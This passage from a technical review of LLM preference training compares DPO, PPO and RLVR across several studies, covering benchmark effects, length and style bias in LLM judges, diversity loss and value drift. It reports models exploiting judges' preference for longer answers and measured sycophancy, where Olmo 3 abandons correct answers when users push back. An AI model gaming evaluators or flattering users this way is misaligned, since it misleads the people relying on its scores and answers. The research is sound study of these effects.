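| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |
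| GPQA | 45.8 → 48.6 | 55.7 → 57.6 | 30.0 → 37.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

When the team repeated its evaluations, the standard deviation of scores was typically about 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval and less than 0.6 on the other capability benchmarks. Most of these changes are larger than that. They also differ greatly from the results for Zephyr and Tülu 2, where DPO improved chat scores and left math and reasoning scores roughly unchanged.

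The Instruct models gained most from DPO, but they may partly have been recovering skills they already had. The team began Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint. At 7B, that checkpoint scored 69.6 on AIME 2024, but its score fell to 6.7 after further SFT on direct answers. The model had solved many of these problems when it could reason at length, and DPO may have taught it to show more of its working again. Ettinger and colleagues found that limiting the length difference between chosen and rejected answers lowered AIME and MATH scores, which fits this explanation.

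Ordinary imitation might also have helped the 7B Instruct model. Without reasoning traces, Qwen3 32B scores 27.9 on AIME 2024, far above the 7B model's 6.7. The imitation control above doesn't rule this out because it used a Think checkpoint. The 32B Instruct model's results are harder to explain by imitation because after DPO it beat Qwen3 32B on AIME 2024 (35.2 to 27.9) and ZebraLogic (51.1 to 28.4).

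RLVR reversed some of DPO's effects. After RLVR, the 32B Think model's IFEval score rose from 80.6 to 89.0, more than making up for the loss under DPO. A much longer RLVR run, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, raised IFEval to 93.8 but erased DPO's chat gain, lowering AlpacaEval 2 to the SFT checkpoint's score of 69.1.

### Why the best SFT checkpoint may not be the best start for DPO

An SFT checkpoint's scores measure its current performance, but its performance after DPO also depends on which answers it can give besides its usual ones. Developers tend to want to start DPO from the checkpoint with the highest scores. Ettinger and colleagues chose theirs by benchmark results and hands-on testing, and merged two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

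Suppose checkpoint A has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a test, while checkpoint B solves the same 65% of the problems every time and never solves the rest. B scores higher on a single attempt, but with four attempts per problem, A finds a correct solution to about 97% of the problems and B still finds 65%. Further training that makes good answers more probable therefore has correct answers to reinforce on more problems with A. Longer SFT can make a model more like B by concentrating probability on fewer answers.

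The preference data also has to suit the checkpoint. Training on pairs in which Qwen's 72B model was ranked above its 32B model harmed Tülu's SFT checkpoint, but the same pairs might help a stronger model. Zephyr did worse after longer DPO when it had been trained for more than one epoch of SFT. A direct test would run the same DPO on several SFT checkpoints and compare the final scores.

The Olmo 3 team ran a similar test one stage later, training the 7B Think model with 1,000 steps of RLVR, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The average score over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three stages. These scores come from single evaluation runs, and the three-stage model had more training in total.

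The DPO checkpoint's answers varied less than the SFT checkpoint's, but it was still more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once when given several attempts, up to 32. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO extended the range of problems the model could solve, rather than just making it more consistent on those it could already sometimes solve.

For the Instruct models, DPO with length control gave lower benchmark scores than DPO without it, but it made the later RLVR training steadier and led to a better final model. The team suspects that shorter answers make better use of the 8,000-token limit that applied during RLVR at 7B.

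### Reliability in reasoning that a solver can check

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether DPO teaches a model to solve new problems or to solve familiar ones more reliably. Their models translate a question into a short logic program and run it with Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To show that a conclusion follows from some facts, the model adds the conclusion's negation to them. If Z3 finds a contradiction, the conclusion follows. The model can read the solver's output, fix its program and rerun it before answering.

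A teacher model attempted each training problem several times. Attempts that reached the right answer with a meaningful, working program became both the SFT examples and the chosen side of the DPO pairs. The rejected side included failed attempts and some right answers with weak logical support. Both sides came from the same teacher, so they differed in the quality of the attempt, whereas Olmo 3 paired responses from a strong and a weak model.

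The team trained Qwen models of three sizes and gave each one four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks.

| Model | Stage | Correct per attempt | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
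| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

At 4B, the SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model also solved 25 that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model didn't. DPO therefore added a net 17 problems solved at least once but about 180 solved on all four attempts, so it mainly made the model more reliable. However, SFT had already produced about 90% of the total improvement in reliability, and the DPO gain shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.8 if every benchmark is weighted equally.

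The SFT model already solved 99.5% of these problems at least once, which left little room for any other result. A separate test on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks is more informative. It also includes a copy of the 4B model that received more SFT instead of DPO, with the same amount of computation.

| Training | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.5% | 40.9% |
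| SFT, then DPO | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 70.0% | 44.0% |

DPO helped the model solve almost no new problems here, even though many were still unsolved. More SFT improved reliability just as much as DPO did, but it solved slightly fewer problems overall and scored lower per attempt, 59.1% against 60.3%. The reliability gain therefore doesn't seem to require rejected answers.

Further imitation hurt Zephyr and Olmo 3 but helped here, possibly because Ganguly and colleagues kept only examples with a correct answer and a working program, so the models may have had more to learn from repeating them. DPO did make the models more efficient. The 4B model averaged 12,720 tokens per attempt after DPO, compared with 13,700 after SFT, and called the solver less often.

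### Which open reasoning models keep a preference stage

When Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, most open reasoning models had no preference stage. Ettinger and colleagues list OpenThoughts3 and s1 as models trained only with SFT, and name SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, as an exception that used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. They say researchers had mostly treated preference training as a way to match human values and tastes, so teams that wanted better math or code left it out.

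Other developers skip both SFT and preference training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and Ai2 released its own version of this approach, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, so that researchers could study how pretraining data affects the results. Ai2 kept DPO in its main models because DPO improved them after imitation had stopped helping and gave RLVR a better starting point. Sequent-Prover's developers kept it for reliability and efficiency.

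It is less clear whether DPO is still worthwhile before a very long reinforcement learning run. Ai2's comparison of the two starting points used a 7B model and stopped after 1,000 steps, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B trained for 2,300 steps and was still improving when the team ran out of computing time.

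## How much of the gain in chat scores is length and style

In Zephyr and Tülu 2, DPO raised chat scores much more clearly than scores on tests with fixed answers. An LLM judge gave the chat scores, and Tülu 2's answers also got longer with DPO. So perhaps preference optimization mostly teaches a model to write the way judges like, which often means writing longer answers.

Length bias can affect chat scores in both training and evaluation. If the people or models labeling the preference pairs tend to pick the longer answer, training makes the model write longer answers. If the judge in the final test has the same bias, it scores those answers higher for their length.

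### A small bias in the labels and a large one in the reward model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains machine-written dialogues in which some of the worse answers came from a model told to be unhelpful.

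| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations measure how closely the reward model's scores follow length across eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer is only slightly better than choosing at random, yet the scores follow length more closely there than on the other two datasets.

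To find out why, the team tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each pair during training. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. The pairs it ranked confidently were mostly those where the answers clearly differed in length, and when it was confidently wrong, the shorter answer was usually the better one. This is probably because length is easy to learn from these labels and quality is hard, so a weak link between length and preference in the data becomes a strong one in the scores.

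The team then removed preference pairs until longer answers won as often as they lost. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy fell only to 61.9% and the correlation with length disappeared, so the reward model there could learn something other than length. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even with balanced data.

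### Rewarding length and nothing else

For their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already gone through SFT. In one version they replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 120, a 120-token answer gets a reward of 1, and answers of 60 or 180 tokens get 0.5. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct or even on topic.

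The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model. For each task, LLM judges designed to imitate human raters compared answers on 500 prompts.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
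| The same, without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models on all three tasks, even though the reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

But the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than ordinary SFT answers, while PPO with the length formula won 56% of comparisons with an average of only 118 tokens. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made answers much longer but removed nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by adding descriptive detail. If so, rewarding length can indirectly improve content, which accounts for some of the gain attributed to length.

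They also measured how much of PPO's reward gain remained among answers of similar length. They sorted answers into 20-token bins, compared the SFT and PPO models' average rewards within each bin, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose PPO raises the average reward of short answers from 0 to 0.1 and that of long answers from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 10% to 90%, the overall average reward rises by 0.9, but only 0.1 of that comes from better answers at a given length.

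By this measure, length-independent improvements accounted for 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the SFT and PPO models' answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

Some variants of PPO improved answers without making them much longer. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut PPO's average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges preferred the shorter answers in 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, so most of the extra length had brought no measurable benefit. On Stack, PPO with the length-balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The length-balanced reward model did not help on RLCD, where PPO trained with it won only 44% of comparisons.

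### Why DPO writes longer answers than its data contains

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that DPO would have the same problem. Park, Rafailov and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from the SFT model, gave longer answers.

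The small bias in the labels can't explain a doubling by itself. Park and colleagues compared answer length with the reward implied by the DPO model, which is β times the log-ratio of an answer. The two had little or no correlation on answers from the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the model's own answers. The model had moved into a range of lengths where the data contained no examples to correct it, much as PPO can exploit a reward model on unfamiliar text.

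Their remedy starts from the penalized objective and subtracts a further penalty of α for each token. Repeating DPO's derivation with the new objective gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. The loss then starts as if the margin were already 0.5, so the pair's weight in the first update is 0.38 rather than 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one.

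With the same β, the length penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rates, even though the GPT-4 judge tends to favor longer answers. When answers were about equally long, a model with the penalty and a low β had a win rate close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than a standard DPO model with a high β. This shows that preference training can improve something other than length, but the experiment doesn't measure the gain over SFT because both models had gone through DPO.

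On the dialogue data, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made answers longer and moved the model further from the SFT model. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues think standard DPO quickly learns length, which is an easy feature, and then fails to learn the harder ones. However, they tested only one small model.

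*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes longer answers partly to DPO's loss, which it proves is sensitive to length. Its modified loss gave better results with answers 10–40% shorter.

### Correcting a win rate for length

A length-biased judge remains a problem even if training is perfect. On AlpacaEval 2, just changing a model's instructions can raise its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, which by definition score 50%. Telling the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

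Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms measure the overall strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt. The middle term depends on the difference in length divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. The final score is the average predicted probability over all 805 prompts, with the middle term set to zero after fitting.

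If a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, φ = 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer on every prompt, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

Real leaderboard entries moved by similar amounts. The last model in this table was trained with DPO, and its entry used the best of 16 sampled answers to each prompt.

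| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The Snorkel model was 19 points ahead of GPT-4 in the raw scores and level with it in the corrected ones. More generally, the open models that had gone through preference training fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that such models had exploited the judge's bias.

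The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for a real difference is modest (p = 0.07). The corrected score can still be gamed. When the team cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest intact, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. A safeguard they added to the regression reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.

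A length-corrected win rate is still an imperfect measure of quality. If a model writes more because it covers points that the baseline leaves out, the correction can remove some of the credit for those points. It also doesn't adjust for headings, lists or a friendly tone.

### Headings, lists and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so the length difference counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

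| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

For two otherwise equal models, a one-unit increase in the normalized length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Formatting matters much less once the regression includes length. The coefficients in the middle row are probably larger because longer answers also tend to have more lists and headings.

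Controlling for all four style features changed some models' ranks considerably, but the top three stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

Both analyses are observational. A model that works through a math problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right, and a regression on votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of correctness. Both analyses also compare finished models, so they don't show how much of each model's style came from its preference stage. The Olmo 3 researchers' toy experiment gives more direct evidence of that stage's effect on style. After DPO on pairs that differed only in their number of headings, the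 model formatted nearly every word as a heading.

### Which gains remain

Some of the improvement remains after controlling for length. DPO roughly doubled the length-controlled win rate of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and raised that of the 32B version from 42.2% to 69.7%. In Tülu 2, too, the largest raw gain didn't come with the largest increase in length.

Human raters also favor preference optimization, and InstructGPT's labelers preferred the PPO model's outputs to the SFT model's. But the Chatbot Arena votes show that people share some of the model judges' preferences, and InstructGPT didn't correct for length. A quirk of GPT-4 can't explain its result, but a preference for longer answers still could.

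Style affects scores less on tests with fixed answers, where a program checks only whether the answer is correct. The Olmo 3 Instruct models' large math gains after DPO are therefore hard to attribute to judge bias, even if longer answers with more working contributed.

A model can have a high win rate and still follow simple instructions poorly. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, one trained on Magpie, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, clearly beat Tülu 3 on AlpacaEval 2 but did far worse on IFEval. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows a milder version of the same pattern.

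| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie 8B | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5 | 82.4 |

The win rates are corrected for length, so verbosity alone is an unlikely explanation. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers overall, while IFEval measures only whether the model followed specific instructions. These models differ in all their training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. But within a single pipeline, DPO also raised the Olmo 3 Think models' AlpacaEval scores and lowered their IFEval scores.

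*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly with a large collection of benchmarks and found that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A rise in win rate after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the model improved on anything the judge didn't evaluate.

### Better on new inputs, but less varied

If preference training only taught a model to please one judge on familiar prompts, its advantage should shrink on unfamiliar ones. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing SFT and PPO, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and GPT-4 as the judge.

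One study trained models to summarize Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. PPO beat SFT on both Reddit and news, and the two methods' scores fell by about the same amount on news. The study also tested existing general instruction-following models on the AlpacaEval prompts and on a harder set of prompts, each with several steps that built on one another. PPO again did better on every test. Its score against reference answers fell about as much as SFT's on AlpacaEval, but much less on the multi-step prompts.

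These results are evidence against a narrow fit to the training prompts, but they don't show how much of the gain is style. The PPO models tended to write longer answers, GPT-4 judged them, and a preference for length would carry over very well to new prompts.

PPO's gains came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed. PPO's summaries varied much less than SFT's in their word sequences. They also varied much less in meaning, which the researchers measured using a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. A measure based on whether summaries contradicted one another showed no meaningful difference between the two models.

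They also took one summary of each post and compared these across posts. PPO's summaries were only slightly less varied than SFT's, but the difference suggests that the model leaned toward a particular kind of text whatever the input. The reward model alone doesn't account for this, because when the team used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across posts was at least as high as SFT's on the same two measures.

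Some loss of variety is expected from the penalized objective. Its best solution multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With β = 0.05, the value in this experiment, scoring 0.1 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by about 7.4. By the same formula, a stronger KL penalty should restore variety, but raising β reduced both performance and the variety of summaries of the same post. The team has no explanation for this, and the result suggests that the optimum is a poor guide to what PPO reaches.

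This study's evidence for a loss of diversity comes from summaries. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and PPO, possibly because the measures suit short texts and are distorted by longer answers.

Later work has made the cause of the diversity loss less clear. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures the spread of next-token probabilities or the variety of whole answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 models from the Olmo 3 family through their training stages on 15 tasks. A training method's effect on diversity depended on the data that came before it, so one can't assign a fixed loss of diversity to DPO or reinforcement learning. The loss was in the models'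 parameters, not a side effect of making them write out their reasoning.

Developers may be able to recover some of the variety during preference training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to PPO. This increased output diversity over ordinary PPO by 16.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 6.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On UltraFeedback's prompts, the wording of these models was more varied than that of the SFT models.

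## Values and sycophancy before and after the preference stage

A chat model may lean toward one side of the immigration debate, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects, with little effect on most benchmark averages. Preference optimization could change these tendencies unintentionally, because the two answers in a preference pair usually differ in several ways.

### Measuring a model's stance

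In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and tested them at intervals during training. For SFT they used either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca's machine-written tasks. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback or from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness.

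The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o assigns each answer probabilities for three stances on the topic: support, neutral and oppose. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities across its answers on that topic. Drift is the change in that average over a training stage, so if support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.83, the drift is +0.53. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

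### SFT and ordinary preference data

SFT changed stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than even-handed answers.

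The next table gives the drift from preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
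| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call this minimal drift and conclude that preference optimization rarely changes the values set by SFT. That conclusion seems too strong, because the neutral share fell in all nine cases and several of the changes are as large as the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. The models took sides more often after preference training, perhaps because they had learned to refuse from WildChat and UltraFeedback's ratings favor helpfulness.

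Still, most of these drifts are smaller than WildChat's, which the team plausibly attributes to preference pairs that gave the model little signal to change its stance. They estimated the stances of chosen and rejected answers in both preference datasets and found little difference in most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

### Pairs built to disagree

To test this explanation, the team took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was labeled as chosen, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how much the chosen stance gained in the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

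| Topic | Support chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Opposition chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Average of 11 topics | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

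DPO can reverse a model's stance when the chosen answers express the opposite one. Training on the same prompts and answers about abortion moved the model almost all the way to support or to opposition, depending only on which answer was labeled "chosen".

The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and SimPO's smaller shifts to its fixed margin. But they ran DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO, and that alone could account for much of DPO's larger shifts.

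PPO's stability also depended on the SFT data. In models that started from Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36, and by as much as 0.54 on economic policy, when the preference data favored opposing answers. The average for DPO was 0.27. This contradicts the claim that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT. However, the tables for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca contain identical drift figures, so at least one table is probably a copying error, and it's unclear which model these numbers describe.

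The team also argues that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favors and only partly shifts it toward others. The WildChat-trained Qwen model fits this pattern, moving an average of 0.44 toward support and 0.23 toward opposition. The Llama model does not fit, because it moved slightly further toward opposition, but its support may have started higher and had less room to rise.

### Five training paths with opposed survey answers

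Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They made 11 versions of the data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

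They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. Each DPO pair combined one answer from each of the two groups so that the answers would differ in values.

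The agreement score is the share of answers matching the first group, out of all answers that match either group. If 70% of the training examples favor Democrats and the model then sides with them on 90 of 100 questions, the score is 0.9 and the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. On questions whose paraphrases were in the training data, every path amplified the imbalance. Paths ending in GRPO amplified it least, while SFT alone and paths ending in DPO amplified it most. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but usually by less than the imbalance in the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the amplification.

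The paths differed more when the team tried to remove a preference. The team started from Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every checkpoint back to neutral. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and an extreme checkpoint needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Some paths that used GRPO couldn't restore neutrality with any mixture of answers.

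DPO's loss predicts this behavior. Suppose a share $p$ of the pairs on a question prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B to A. The loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 the last factor is 1, so the optimum is the starting checkpoint, however one-sided it is. At β = 0.1, the value in this study, $p$ = 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a small imbalance can have a large effect. If the starting checkpoint gives A a 99% probability, about 61% of the pairs would need to favor B for the optimum to be an even split. The SFT optimum doesn't depend on the starting checkpoint, because SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Real training stops before either optimum. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times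 as high as DPO's, which would help them overwrite an earlier preference.

How easily an instruction changed a model's answers depended on its earlier preference, even when its final preference looked the same. In two-stage runs that ended up leaning Democratic, an instruction to give the Republican answer flipped 39% of the relevant answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% if the model had leaned Democratic from the start.

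Both studies find that SFT has a lasting effect and that DPO shifts values when the preference pairs differ in values. Their main conclusions differ mostly because Bhatia and colleagues, who found modest drift, used general-purpose pairs, while Liu and colleagues used only pairs with opposed opinions. The KL penalty may not fully explain PPO's stability, because Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs had none and still amplified least. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning loses its training signal when nearly all the sampled answers agree. This could apply to PPO too, since a model that almost never opposes immigration produces few opposing answers to reinforce.

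### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

The value differences in those experiments were deliberate, but in Olmo 3, DPO strengthened sycophancy that nobody had put into the data on purpose. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged the answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the textbook disagrees. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. In a separate test, the user also named a specific wrong answer.

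| Model and type of challenge | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

When a user challenged an answer without suggesting another, Olmo 3 gave in more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and the rate stayed at that level through RLVR. When the user named a wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in almost every time, so the rate had little room to rise. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the challenge, ranging from 0% to 92% across the 11 challenges after DPO.

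Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. Its preference data came from a pool of models with GPT-4o as the judge, whereas about half of Olmo 3's pairs were delta pairs, in which a strong model's answer is always chosen over a weak one's. The team trained the Olmo SFT checkpoint on each kind alone, and the sycophancy rate was 38.1% with delta pairs and 21.1% with GPT-judged pairs. The team then replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with delta pairs from the same two Qwen3 models. DPO on this version raised Tülu's rate from 11.4% to 27.0%. Because the prompts were unchanged and Tülu has a different base model from Olmo, the rise came from the answers.

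### How harmless-looking pairs can carry the trait

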